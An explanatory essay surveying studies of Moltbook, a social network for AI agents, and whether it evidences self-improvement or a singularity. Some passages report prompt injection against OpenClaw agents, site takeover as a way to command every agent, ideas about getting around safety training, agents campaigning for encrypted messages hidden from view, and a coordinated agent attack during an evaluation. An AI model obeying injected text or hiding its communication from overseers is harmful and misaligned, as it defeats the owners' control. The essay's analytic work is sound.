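The number of comments per post can have a heavy-tailed distribution even if the agents never read one another's posts. This happens if new posts keep arriving and each new comment goes to a post chosen at random, with a probability proportional to the number of comments the post already has. A site that lists popular posts first would direct comments in roughly this way.

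*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) makes the same point about short paths. If two agents are linked whenever one replied to the other, agents in the main network are on average 2.91 steps apart, slightly closer than Facebook users were in the early 2010s. Many networks that aren't social also have short paths, because a few long-range links are enough to create them.

Similar patterns in human and agent discussions can have different causes. On both Reddit and Moltbook, discussions with longer chains of replies are narrower, and depth and width are related in almost the same way. In one standard model of branching conversation, a discussion that grows from 25 comments to 100 becomes twice as deep and twice as wide. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia's estimates imply that on Moltbook it becomes about 4.6 times as wide but only 15% deeper, because the agents mostly add replies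 to the original post.

Voting on Moltbook also differed from voting on Reddit. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that the checklist Moltbook gave its agents included commenting but, at first, not upvoting. That might explain why votes were scarce, but not why they increased less with comments than on Reddit, because a general reluctance to vote would lower the count for small and large discussions alike. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia ruled out four other explanations but did not identify the cause.

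### How much conversation was there?

Holtz studied Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Posts got an average of 7.7 direct replies, but 93.5% of comments got none, and no chain was more than five comments deep. When one agent replied to another, the second agent replied to the first at some point in only 19.7% of cases. On some human networks the figure is 30% to 70%.

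Zerhoudi and colleagues found that this *reciprocity* was even lower in later data, at 3.3% for the 40 days to 9 March. The counts in the two papers are consistent with the same formula, so a different definition probably doesn't explain the fall. Accounts that flooded the site with comments may explain part of it, since each would have created thousands of one-way links.

Holtz found that 34.1% of early messages were exact duplicates, and that seven texts, including cryptocurrency promotions, made up 16.1% of everything written. The remaining messages had few words in common, so senders copied the popular texts without adapting them. Verbatim copies are poor evidence that agents learned from one another, because a single script can send the same text thousands of times.

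Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. They also ran a classifier trained on human debates and social media, which found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of message pairs, support in 34.2% and conflict in 0.01%. The median first comment came after 55 seconds, which they treat as further evidence that the exchanges were empty. That is less convincing, because a language model can read and answer a post within seconds.

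Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of threads contained no reply to a comment, whereas De Marzo, Marin and Garcia put the share at 13.2%. The second figure covers only discussions with at least 25 comments, while the typical thread in the first dataset had two commenters. The second figure also covers seven more months than the first. Around 1 March, Moltbook changed its checklist to instruct agents to respond to activity on their own posts first, which could have led to more replies to comments in later threads. Zerhoudi and colleagues saw no such effect, but they had only four days of data after the change.

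### Did contact change what agents wrote?

Li, Li and Zhou tested influence most directly in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). They define *AI socialization* as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction in a society of AI agents. To detect it, they converted each post into an *embedding*, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

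In one test, the researchers looked at whether votes affected what agents posted next. They took a run of each agent's posts, for instance ten, picked out the most and least popular 30%, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the popular ones. On average they were not, and shuffling the votes at random hardly changed the results.

Li and colleagues also tested whether an agent's posts became more like a post it had commented on. They compared a set of the agent's posts from before the comment, typically 20, with the same number from after it. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the post the agent had commented on than the earlier ones were. The result was much the same for random posts from that day that the agent had not commented on.

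Agents with at least ten posts changed only a little between the first and second halves of their history. The changes went in unrelated directions and did not bring the agents closer to the site's average. Li and colleagues also posted questions asking agents to name influential users or posts. The agents did not agree on any, and many referred to things they had made up.

The random comparisons make this the most careful evidence on influence, but the tests could miss a lot of influence. An agent needs about 40 posts to be included in the comment test, but the average agent in the *MoltNet* dataset (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) wrote seven. The vote test can't use posts without votes, and more than half of all posts got none. Until the March checklist, Moltbook also did not tell agents to look at the responses to their posts, so they may not have seen the feedback they would need in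 order to adapt.

Embeddings also mainly capture what a post is about. An agent could learn something useful, such as to avoid a malicious program after reading a warning about it, without writing about anything new.

#### The influence of the instruction files

Moltbook's instructions had a much clearer effect on agents' activity than other agents did. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 41 archived copies of the files that agents load from the site, identified six changes to the files and compared activity before and after each one.

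On 8 February, new rules limited what an agent could do on its first day, and average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. The March checklist included an instruction not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became a step in the checklist, and even then the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

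These comparisons have no control group, and other things were changing at the same time. After a ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community, such posts fell by 83%, but total posting fell too, so their share dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%. The first-day limits may have worked partly because the site blocked further actions, rather than because agents followed the rules. Blocking can't fully explain the effect, though, since new agents still averaged 3.6 posts on a day when the rules allowed three.

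Despite these doubts, the large shifts suggest that text could change what agents did if it reached them as an instruction. Because the text came from the site's operators, the shifts are not evidence that agents influenced one another.

### Do the studies contradict each other?

Feng and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion than the other researchers. They merged ten public datasets to follow 148,335 agents from 27 January to 28 February, and report that agents "respond strongly to social rewards" and enforce norms. Their evidence for these claims varies in quality.

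To test whether rewards made agents more active, Feng and colleagues calculated what share of an agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. They take anything above 50% to mean that the reward made the agent more active. Among the agents with the most karma, the site's running score for popularity, the share averaged about 60%. But the share can exceed 50% even if an agent's pace never changes. An agent that posts once a day for 20 days, and whose sixth post is the most popular, has a share of 70%. Agents in the middle of the ranking had a share of about 35%, which by the same reading would mean that success made them less active.

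They also found that 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts less similar to their profile descriptions after their most popular post than before it. Similarity fell sharply, from 0.345 to 0.256. However, agents in general moved away from their profiles during their first week, so some of this drift would have happened without any reward. The main analyses of both claims lack a comparison with what chance would produce.

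The evidence on norms comes from reactions to a flood of automated posts using mbc-20, a system for creating ("minting") and trading tokens on Moltbook. These made up 57.2% of all posts in the dataset and 96% of those on 9 February. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 distinct posts discussing the flood, including 305 complaints. One read "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam — zero actual conversations". Chen and colleagues add that agents coined the insult "LinkedIn Molty" for generic, inauthentic posts.

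The complaints are real, and if they count as enforcing norms, Zerhoudi and colleagues go too far in saying that they found no evidence of agents doing so. But there was only about one complaint for every 2,000 mbc-20 posts, and Feng and colleagues do not show that any spammer stopped because of one. Moltbook itself deleted tens of thousands of posts.

| Question | What Feng and colleagues measured | What the sceptics measured | Facts or words? |
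|---|---|---|---|
| Do agents respond to upvotes? | How many posts followed the most popular one, and how well they fitted the agent's profile | Li and colleagues: whether posts became more like the popular ones | Mostly words; an agent can post more, and stray from its profile, without imitating its successes |
| Do agents enforce norms? | Written complaints about spam | Zerhoudi and colleagues: downvotes and other signs of moderation | Both; complaints exist, but whether they amount to enforcement depends on the definition |
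| Do communities have their own norms? | Whether a community has at least one recurring type of post; 68.8% did | Zerhoudi and colleagues: whether it keeps to its subject; 92.5% mixed nearly all subjects | Words; a community can have a standard type of post and no common subject |
| Do agents clash? | Hostility towards another agent, as judged by a language model | Zerhoudi and colleagues: disagreement between arguments | Mostly words; an insult need not contain an argument |

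The two sides agree on the basic facts about how the agents interacted. Feng and colleagues put reciprocity at 2.9%, close to the sceptics' 3.3%, and they too describe the conversation as shallow.

The best sign that agents reacted to what they read is in their data on hostility. After a hostile post, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% otherwise. After a hostile first comment, the share rose from 11.1% to 25.9%, although a provocative subject could have produced both the first comment and the later ones. These reactions are compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because a language model responds to the text it is given, but its later posts may show no trace of the exchange.

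### Did anyone test whether agents became more capable?

Chen and colleagues treated Moltbook as an informal learning community, like the forums where people teach one another programming. They analysed 231,080 posts and 1.55 million comments from 27 January to 16 February. Some posts contained things worth learning. In one, an agent reported that a scan of 286 *skills*, the add-on instructions that OpenClaw agents can install, had found a weather skill that was a disguised program for stealing passwords and keys. Posts about how to build something averaged 47.5 comments in the first 11 days, more than any other type.

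But the agents posted about nine statements for every question, counting a post as a question if its title had a question mark. In the first 11 days, questions averaged 41 comments and statements 31, so a lack of replies doesn't explain why the agents asked so few. About 93% of comments responded to the original post rather than to another comment, compared with 50% to 70% on Reddit. By the last week of the study, the average post got only 1.7 comments, and most posts got none.

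Chen and colleagues say they cannot measure whether agents learn "in any cognitive sense". A test could instead check whether agents complete more tasks after using what they found on Moltbook, but none of these studies did so.

In principle, the agents could have learned from one another. Browsing a forum does not change the weights of their language models, but an agent can save a lesson in its memory file or install a skill that another agent recommends. Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents have no persistent memory between sessions, but this overlooks OpenClaw's memory files. The researchers saw only what agents posted, not these files, which are usually on the owners' computers.

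Researchers could test this by giving two groups of identical agents the same tasks. One group would first read practical advice from Moltbook, and the other would read unrelated posts of the same length. If the first group did better on tasks that the advice did not solve outright, its agents would have gained a skill from the site. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper similarly compared versions of an agent on fixed benchmarks.

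Without such a test, agents' own reports of progress are weak evidence. One post in Chen and colleagues' data is titled "150 runs later: What a recursive self-improvement loop actually looks like". In the passage they quote, a scheduled program starts the agent every 15 minutes to do the next item on a plan, and the agent writes a new plan when no items are left. The passage describes how the work was organised but does not show whether it got any better.

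### Limits common to the studies

All of these researchers worked from what Moltbook's interface gave them, and this differed a great deal with the date and method of collection.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 13,875 | 115,031 |
| Chen and colleagues | 27 January–16 February | 231,080, without spam | 1.55 million |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January–28 February | 1.04 million | 3.2 million |
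| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 1.31 million | 6.7 million |
| De Marzo, Marin and Garcia | 27 January–6 October | 4.19 million | 19.6 million |

Moltbook was reporting 12 million comments when Chen and colleagues wrote. They collected only about an eighth of these because they took at most the first 100 under each post. Early comments are more likely than later ones to reply to the post itself, so the sample may make conversations look shallower than they were.

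Deleted posts matter even more. Between 9 and 16 February, 57,093 posts disappeared, most of them spam, so researchers who downloaded the site before then collected far more token advertisements than those who downloaded it later. Spam filters have a similar effect. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia excluded fewer than 1% of posts as flooded with spam, but those posts held about half of the comments in their dataset.

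Most of the studies also cover a short period. The paper by Li and colleagues is dated 19 February, so they had at most about three weeks of data. Few agents stayed long enough to show slow changes. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' 40-day dataset, 92.7% of the agents with at least five actions had stopped at least two days before the end. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia followed the site for eight months, but studied its overall statistics, not whether individual agents changed.

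Nobody knows how many language models the agents ran on. Only 1.5% named a model in their profiles, and 89% of those named Claude. If most agents ran on a few models, they could write similar posts because of similar training, without any contact with one another. This would be a serious problem for a study that claimed to find influence, but it matters less for Li and colleagues, who looked for changes over time and found almost none.

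Owners' private instructions can affect the evidence both for and against learning. An owner who rewrites an agent's character file can make the agent seem to have changed through contact with others, and an owner who tells it to keep to one subject can prevent any visible change. An owner might also read a useful post on Moltbook and install the skill it recommends. The agent would then be more capable because of something another agent wrote, even though its owner was the one who learned from the post.

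## Can activity on a network of agents be evidence of a singularity?

Activity on a network of agents would be evidence of an intelligence explosion if the agents were making one another more capable and each gain made further gains easier. The posts that made Moltbook famous are very weak evidence of this, because ordinary language models would probably have written similar posts even without such gains. Several well-informed people still thought the site mattered, partly for reasons that do not depend on what the agents wrote.

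### Why some observers thought the site important

Musk's remark about the singularity was a reaction to Andrej Karpathy, who had called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. *Welcome to Moltbook*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes Karpathy's longer argument. He said about 150,000 agents, each with its own data, tools and instructions, were sharing one persistent scratchpad, and nobody had ever connected so many. He thought the second-order effects of such a network were very hard to anticipate, but might include text that spreads between agents like a virus, or better ways to get around a model's safety training. He also said much of the disagreement was between people who look at the "current point" and people who look at the "current slope".

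Karpathy's claim was more cautious than the headlines. According to *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026), he did not know whether a coordinated "skynet", the hostile network of the *Terminator* films, was forming, but he was sure that the site was a security nightmare. He called the site a "dumpster fire" and conceded that he might be overhyping what people saw that day, but he stood by his view of large agent networks in principle. Futurism nevertheless counts him among the enthusiasts who later retreated.

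Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, found a lot of "science fiction slop" on the site, but also useful technical advice, such as one agent's guide to controlling an Android phone remotely. The technology writer Azeem Azhar, quoted on the blog A Learning a Day, went further and called Moltbook the most important site on the internet for the moment. He thought it was a live experiment in coordination, where communities and norms had emerged that went beyond any single agent's programming.

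Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, likened Moltbook to a Wright brothers demonstration. It had tens of thousands of agents in a messy real-world setting, while most earlier demonstrations had tens or perhaps hundreds. He asked how agents might use the shared scratchpad to influence newcomers or coordinate on a large scale.

None of this amounts to saying that a singularity has begun. The economist Alex Tabarrok, also quoted in *Welcome to Moltbook*, came closer when he wrote that the emerging superintelligence is a network, not a machine. He argued that human intelligence exploded over the last few centuries because people became smarter as a network rather than as individuals.

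Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, similarly argue that language, writing and bureaucracy each created a new collective unit of thought, so the next intelligence explosion should also come from many interacting minds. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, while the system he worked in was more intelligent than he was. They call OpenClaw and Moltbook "embryonic glimpses" of a future with billions of interacting minds.

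Evans and colleagues also write that the intelligence explosion is in a very real sense "already here". They mean a new form of social organisation, not Good's chain of machines that design better machines. Their meaning is closer to the *phase transition* sense of "singularity". A network of agents could create this form of organisation without any agent becoming better at designing AI.

### The argument in steps

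The blogger noise2signal, in *Something weird is happening and it's only going to get weirder*, stated the stronger claim openly. Agents were teaching one another to remember and think better, the best techniques were spreading, and Moltbook had become a "Global Self-Improvement Loop". Together with Karpathy's and Clark's concerns about control, this suggests an argument with four premises:

1. Agents on a shared site pool what they know.
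2. The pooled knowledge makes them more capable.
3. More capable agents add better knowledge to the pool.
4. This cycle can gather speed until people no longer control it.

#### Do the agents pool what they know?

Some of what the agents shared was real. The Android guide was useful, and agents warned one another about malicious software. But they also posted a good deal of fiction. In *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes a post in which an agent thanked another for a new way of working. He first took it for a genuine case of learning. Then he noticed that the agent claimed to have once spent weeks debating software designs. No AI could think about a design for weeks, and this kind of agent had existed for only a few weeks. The owner of another agent found it describing a conversation with him that had never happened.

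The claim by noise2signal relies on agents' reports of their own progress, but an agent that reports a benefit may have invented both the benefit and the problem it solved.

#### Does the pool make them more capable?

An agent on Moltbook could improve by adopting a tool or method from another agent. The usual objection is that reading a post does not change a model's weights, but agents can improve without retraining, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. In a possible example from Lewis, some agents proposed checking whether a skill is safe to install with a method borrowed from Islamic scholars, who use chains of transmission to authenticate sayings of the Prophet. If other agents adopted such a check, they might install fewer malicious programs.

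Posts could also change the weights of later models. Clark imagines someone selecting the Moltbook posts that solved real problems and turning the site into an environment for training future systems. In *Why we need a machine sociology*, Carrigan (2026) similarly expects agents' interactions to alter the setting where developers train models. This is a good reply to the objection about weights, but the loop would then include an AI company's training process, which takes months and depends on the company's staff and chips.

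The more serious problem for this premise is that nobody has shown an improvement. The best example of one agent lastingly influencing another involves AI-Noon, which reminded its owner of Islamic prayer times and had begun to write like a Muslim jurist. Eudaemon_0, a popular agent, took up AI-Noon's distinction between *ikhlas* (sincerity) and *riya* (showing off), and then brought it up everywhere. Alexander suspects that a messaging app kept AI-Noon's words permanently in Eudaemon_0's prompt. If he is right, one agent's text changed another's behaviour for days without retraining, but it made Eudaemon_0 obsessed with the distinction rather than improving it as an agent.

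Evans and colleagues have better evidence that discussion can raise ability, though the discussion they studied happens inside single models. They report that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, simulate debates between different perspectives while working on a problem, and that strengthening these debates improves their accuracy. The debates became more common when training rewarded models only for correct answers. Moltbook rewarded posts with upvotes, so this result gives little reason to expect discussions there to make agents more accurate.

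#### Do more capable agents improve the pool?

As with any self-improvement loop, the cycle fades unless each useful lesson leads, on average, to at least one more of similar value. Agents on a site can therefore write many useful posts and learn from them without any prospect of an intelligence explosion.

The network also needs a way to keep good lessons and discard bad ones, and votes on Moltbook did this badly. One agent, Shellraiser, declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, the most on the site at the time. Alexander thought the site had fewer agents than that, so he concluded that someone had found a way to cheat. The motive may have been to promote a cryptocurrency named after the agent. An article from Liverpool Hope University lists the "King of Moltbook" among governance structures that the agents developed independently, as evidence of collective intelligence. If this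 king is Shellraiser, the example probably shows a person promoting the cryptocurrency.

Alexander also found that agents were much better at starting things than at continuing them. After a few days, the site was full of projects that only their founders had joined. The article from Liverpool Hope University and City AM's *AI just created its own religion. Should we be worried about Moltbook?* both compare the agents to ant colonies. A colony can solve problems that no single ant could, but having many ants is not enough. The ants must also respond to what other ants have done, and Moltbook's agents rarely built on one another's comments.

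#### Could the cycle escape human control?

In February 2026, owners could switch off their agents, and a company such as Anthropic could have cut off OpenClaw's access to its models. Clark warns that the second safeguard disappears once *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are good enough to drive such agents. He is right, but agents being harder to stop would not be evidence that they are improving.

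People could also lose control of the agents even if the agents never improved themselves. Willison points out that each agent fetched instructions from Moltbook every few hours and followed them, so anyone who took over the site could have commanded all of them at once. Agents were also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. *Welcome to Moltbook* quotes one tester who reported that 91% of his injection attacks on OpenClaw succeeded. A harmful message could therefore spread through the network quickly even if no agent became more capable. This makes Karpathy's warning about viruses of text convincing, but evidence that such viruses can spread is not evidence of an intelligence explosion.

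### How much should the dramatic posts count?

Most of the public alarm came from posts about consciousness, secret languages and the end of humanity. Such posts can seem like what one would expect at the start of a singularity, but their weight as evidence also depends on how likely they would be if none were beginning.

Posts that sound like science fiction would be very likely even without a singularity. Language models learn from large amounts of science fiction and forum discussion, and the agents on Moltbook were asked to post on a forum for AIs. The Argument (2026) observes that the agents sounded like Reddit users because their training data contained so much of Reddit. Willison later told an interviewer that when one bot wonders whether it is conscious, others reply and they play out scenes from science fiction. In The Week's summary of the debate, the columnist Dave Lee compares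 the agents to an Elvis impersonator, who will never be Elvis however good the act is.

Moltbook also had precedents. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes Smallville, a 2023 project in which 25 agents played the residents of a small town, and Act I, a 2024 project that brought several chatbots together with people. Findings from such research largely matched what happened on Moltbook. Anthropic had also found that two copies of Claude drifted into discussing cosmic bliss when left to talk about anything.

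Some owners' prompts made dramatic posts even more likely. Alexander found four people or agents willing to discuss their prompts, a tiny and self-selected sample, and most of the prompts were some version of "be crazy" or "go viral". But when he asked his own Claude to take part, it made comments much like the others, so agents didn't need elaborate instructions to write this kind of text.

Suppose someone starts with a 1% probability that a self-improvement loop has begun among the agents, and thinks there is a 95% chance of seeing such posts if it has and a 90% chance if it has not. Out of 10,000 possible cases, 100 have a loop, and 95 of those have the posts. The other 9,900 have no loop, but 8,910 of them also have the posts. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a loop given the posts is therefore 95 out of 9,005, or about 1.05%. The table compares this result with those from other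 assumptions. All the figures are illustrative.

| Observation | Chance of seeing it with a loop | Chance of seeing it without a loop | Probability of a loop afterwards, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic posts | 95% | 90% | 1.05% |
| Dramatic posts, if ordinary models seldom wrote them | 95% | 30% | 3.1% |
| Agents that share lessons keep pulling ahead of identical agents that do not | 50% | 1% | 34% |

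The last observation is much stronger evidence of a loop because it would be so unusual without one, though a loop might well exist without anyone detecting it this way.

Seeing many dramatic posts adds little evidence either, because the posts were not independent. If they had been, a hundred posts, each providing evidence of the same strength, would raise the probability from 1% to about 69%. But many agents probably ran on the same few models, they read the same instructions from the site, and some copied posts word for word. Readers also mostly saw posts that people had shared because they were alarming. *Welcome to Moltbook* argues that most of what happened on the site was real, but that the more viral a post was, the more likely it was to be fake in some way.

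The right figures also depend on what ordinary software is known to do. Yudkowsky remarked that people in 2015 would have taken AIs complaining about their social network, and imagining a better one, as certain proof of sapience. No known program wrote like this then, but such complaints are very weak evidence once many ordinary models produce them.

#### The Facebook bots of 2017

A similar alarm arose in 2017 over two programs at Facebook that bargained with each other over books, hats and balls. The researchers rewarded the programs for getting a good deal. When both learned at once, their messages drifted from normal English into repetitive strings of words, because the reward did not depend on whether the messages were readable. The researchers wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so they kept one program fixed to hold the language closer to English. News reports then claimed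 that Facebook had shut down an AI that had invented its own language.

That reward was likely to produce odd language whether or not the programs were becoming dangerous, just as asking language models to post on a forum for AIs is likely to produce talk of rebellion. The 2017 programs were closer to self-improvement than Moltbook's agents in one respect, because their weights changed as they practised against each other and they got better at bargaining. But they improved only at one small game with a fixed scoring rule.

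Calls for secrecy on Moltbook also had more ordinary explanations. An agent called Eudaemon_0 frightened many readers by campaigning for encrypted messages between agents. But the agent said its owner could read everything it wrote, and Alexander found that this owner had created the messaging app it recommended. He saw the campaign as excessive loyalty to the owner, and perhaps partly direct human control, rather than rebellion.

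### Does a poor first version mean later ones will be harmless?

Sam Altman regarded Moltbook as a fad. Marek Kowalkiewicz, a professor at the Queensland University of Technology, also thought it might soon fade. He sent his own agent to the site, spent $20 in a few hours and found the content "mind-numbingly dull". But he thought it was important that so many agents could go to a website, open accounts and interact. He imagines the agents of twelve busy people meeting online to agree on a date, or the agents of buyers and suppliers negotiating prices.

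This is a better reason to take the site seriously than anything the agents wrote about themselves. But it is a reason to expect more coordination between agents, which is different from self-improvement. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The attack showed that agents can work together in large numbers, but it didn't show that they were making one another more capable.

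Alexander judged Moltbook "not too real yet", but he thought that could change. He blamed the abandoned projects partly on the limits of Claude Opus 4.5, which could complete tasks that take a skilled person about four hours. If that task length doubled every five months, it would reach 160 hours, or a working month, in a little over two years. METR has since estimated the limit for a newer Claude model at 16 hours or more. Agents that once forgot their plans might soon carry them out, so the failures of early 2026 don't show that later networks will fail in the same way.

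Karpathy's distinction between the point and the slope is fair for the same reason. But a slope needs at least two measurements, and Moltbook's first weekend provided only one. Alexander's upward trend comes from tests of individual models, which improved because companies trained better ones. If next year's agents organise themselves more effectively because they run on a better Claude, the improvement will have come from Anthropic rather than from the network. A commenter on Clark's Import AI essay argues that human involvement in the posts changes little, because a shared site where agents read and write should eventually produce emergent effects. That may be correct, but it is a prediction about later networks, and Moltbook provides little evidence for it.

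### Observations that would count

Alexander proposes judging the site by whether its posts have real causes and real effects, without first settling whether the agents mean what they write. A complaint about a tedious project has a real cause if the agent is working on that project and it is going badly. A religion that forbids tool use on the Sabbath has a real effect if its followers stop using tools that day, including when working for their owners.

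A few agents had called a strike for 1 March, when agents would switch to open-source models for 24 hours. Alexander said that even a small strike would make him take Moltbook more seriously. Fewer posts that day would not have been enough to confirm a strike, because Moltbook told agents to post less often at about the same time. The companies that sell access to models would have had to see a drop in use by agents whose owners had not told them to switch.

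A strike by agents would still show only that they had coordinated. The table lists observations that would support each step of the argument that a network is improving itself, along with the ordinary explanation researchers would have to rule out.

| Claim | Observation that would support it | Explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pool what they know | Records that trace a method from one agent's post to another agent's memory file and then to its work | The owner installed the method |
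| The pool makes them more capable | Agents with access to the site beat identical agents without it on new tasks | The site contained the answers |
| More capable agents improve the pool | Lessons written by the improved agents help newcomers more than the earlier lessons did | A company released a better language model |
| The cycle escapes control | Agents keep running and improving after their owners and model suppliers try to stop them | A person is secretly running them |

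The third observation is the closest to recursive self-improvement, and researchers could look for it in a controlled experiment. They would start each round with fresh copies of the same agent, give them only the lessons from the previous round, and test them on new tasks. The language model, computing power and owners' instructions would stay the same. If scores rose by 8 points, then 4, then 2, improvement would be slowing, and if the gains kept halving, their total would approach 16 points. If scores rose by 4 points, then 5, then 6, researchers would have reason to run many more rounds and to find out whether the agents were also getting better at AI research.

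## What have prominent figures claimed, and how were the claims judged?

Several leaders of the AI industry have said that a singularity, or something close to one, has begun, as Musk did in his remark about Moltbook. Altman set out his views in *The Gentle Singularity*, Amodei in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Clark (2026) in *Import AI 477*, which contains a lecture he gave at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. Ma quotes Musk's January posts. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, reproduces Musk's July post and reports public remarks by Hassabis and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia.

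| Date | Speaker and occasion | Claim | Sense of "singularity" implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Altman, essay on his blog | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | Accelerating change along a smooth curve |
| 31 January 2026 | Musk, on X, about Moltbook | "Just the very early stages of the singularity" | Unclear |
| 23 March 2026 | Huang, on Lex Fridman's podcast | AGI had effectively arrived | None, since AGI is a separate claim |
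| 20 May 2026 | Hassabis, after a Google conference | Humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity" | A future event that is now close |
| 22 July 2026 | Musk, on X, about recent AI advances | "We are in the Singularity" | Unclear |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman, on the Relentless podcast | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Probably the same as in his essay |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei, essay calling for a slowdown | Recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry | None stated; RSI in the weak sense |
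| 17 October 2026 | Clark, lecture in Bangkok | "The singularity is here" | AI speeds up all of science and technology until people struggle to keep up |

### What the speakers meant

Altman claimed less in the rest of his essay than in its opening line. He wrote that scientists already reported being two or three times as productive with AI, and that existing tools would help people build better AI systems. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but conceded that it was not the same as an AI system updating its own code without people. Fortune (2025) also took him to mean researchers who use AI, so his claim was about RSI in the weak sense. He also described two other loops, in which money earned from AI pays for more computing infrastructure, and robots might one day build more robots, chip factories and data centres.

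In Ulam's account, human affairs as we know them could not continue past a singularity. Altman's singularity is a large change without a visible break. He expects people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He thinks the decade will probably be wildly different from any before it, though living through the change will "feel impressive but manageable".

Altman made the podcast remark thirteen months later, when asked what drives the heads of technology companies. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* quotes the longer answer, in which he says that ten years ago he and his colleagues talked about this moment at lunch "in a very not serious way". He was explaining why he finds the work important, not announcing a new result.

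Musk's meaning is less clear. On 30 January the investor Bill Lee reacted to Moltbook by posting "We're in the singularity", and Musk replied "Yeah". The next day Musk called it the very early stages of the singularity and added that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. If he was judging by energy use, his remark would have been just as true in 1950. Shivam writes that Musk endorsed Altman's framing in July, but Musk's post is dated three days before the podcast came out.

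Shivam also counts Huang among those who invoked the singularity, although the Huang statement he reports is about AGI. By August, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Huang was dismissing talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up". Hassabis called the current progress of agents a dress rehearsal, which implies that the singularity is still to come.

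Brinsa summarises the main worry in Amodei's essay as AI increasingly building the next generation of AI. In the weak sense, AI had already been doing this for some time. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. He adds that attempts to have models train new AI systems brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risks, replies in the same article that companies are now much closer to such leaps. If Aguirre is right, what is new in Amodei's statement is how much this feedback now contributes.

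### Do the speakers define the term?

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that, as far as he knows, none of the executives has explained what they mean. Musk's posts and Altman's podcast remark do contain no explanation. Marcus says Altman's essay contains none either, and he also calls it self-contradictory.

In the essay, Altman writes that progress follows one smooth exponential curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is in tension with his saying "This is the moment" about July 2026. An exponential curve grows by the same percentage over any ten years, so no date on it is special, and Altman needs a threshold to justify singling out July 2026.

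The event horizon in Altman's first sentence is a threshold, and a comparison by Nick Bostrom shows how it might fit with a smooth curve. Bostrom told Business Insider that someone falling into a black hole would cross its event horizon without noticing anything, although they could never return. Humanity might enter a singularity in the same way. This comparison makes Altman's picture coherent, but it isn't evidence that the picture is true. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies from its mass and spin, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI. If the crossing can't be noticed from inside, Altman has no obvious way of knowing that it has happened. For the same reason, the fact that daily life feels normal is poor evidence that it hasn't.

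Since the executives had offered no definition, Marcus tried several himself:

- If the singularity means that people merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces, as Kurzweil has described it, it has clearly not happened.
- If it means technological growth beyond human control, it has not happened either, because people can still switch the systems off.
- If it means that nobody can see into the future any more, he doubts that we are there yet.
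- If it means machines that far surpass any person, as in Good's article, he finds the claim laughable. He lists ten feats from a bet about AGI that he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and by his count current AI can manage no more than two.

Marcus's first and last answers are convincing. But his ten feats test whether machines have reached the top of human ability, whereas Musk in January and Altman in his essay said that a process had started. An intelligence explosion would have to begin with machines that still fail most of his list. How much each generation of models contributes to the next would be a more useful measure of whether one has begun.

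In his October lecture, Clark gives the definition that Marcus had asked for in July. He defines the singularity as a future in which AI systems drastically speed up scientific and technical progress as a whole, until people find it hard to keep up. He quotes Vinge in support, although in Vinge's stronger version, greater-than-human intelligence drives the progress.

Clark's definition has the advantage that one could roughly check it by measuring how fast science advances. But he tells the audience to expect the whole pace of science to speed up "in the coming years". By his own definition, then, he has described signs that a singularity is approaching or starting. In the newsletter's introduction he writes that we are in its "early stages", which fits his argument better than "The singularity is here".

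### Do the claims fit the speakers' other statements?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Business Insider that he did not think the threshold had been met and did not think Altman believed it had. Shivam reports that Russell pointed to Altman's statement the month before that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense can hardly be under way at OpenAI if AI does not yet do a significant fraction of its research.

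Altman's earlier prediction leads to the same conclusion. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, he predicted in 2025 that AI would exceed human intelligence across the board by 2030. If he believed in July 2026 that this was still to come, he cannot have meant that superintelligence had arrived.

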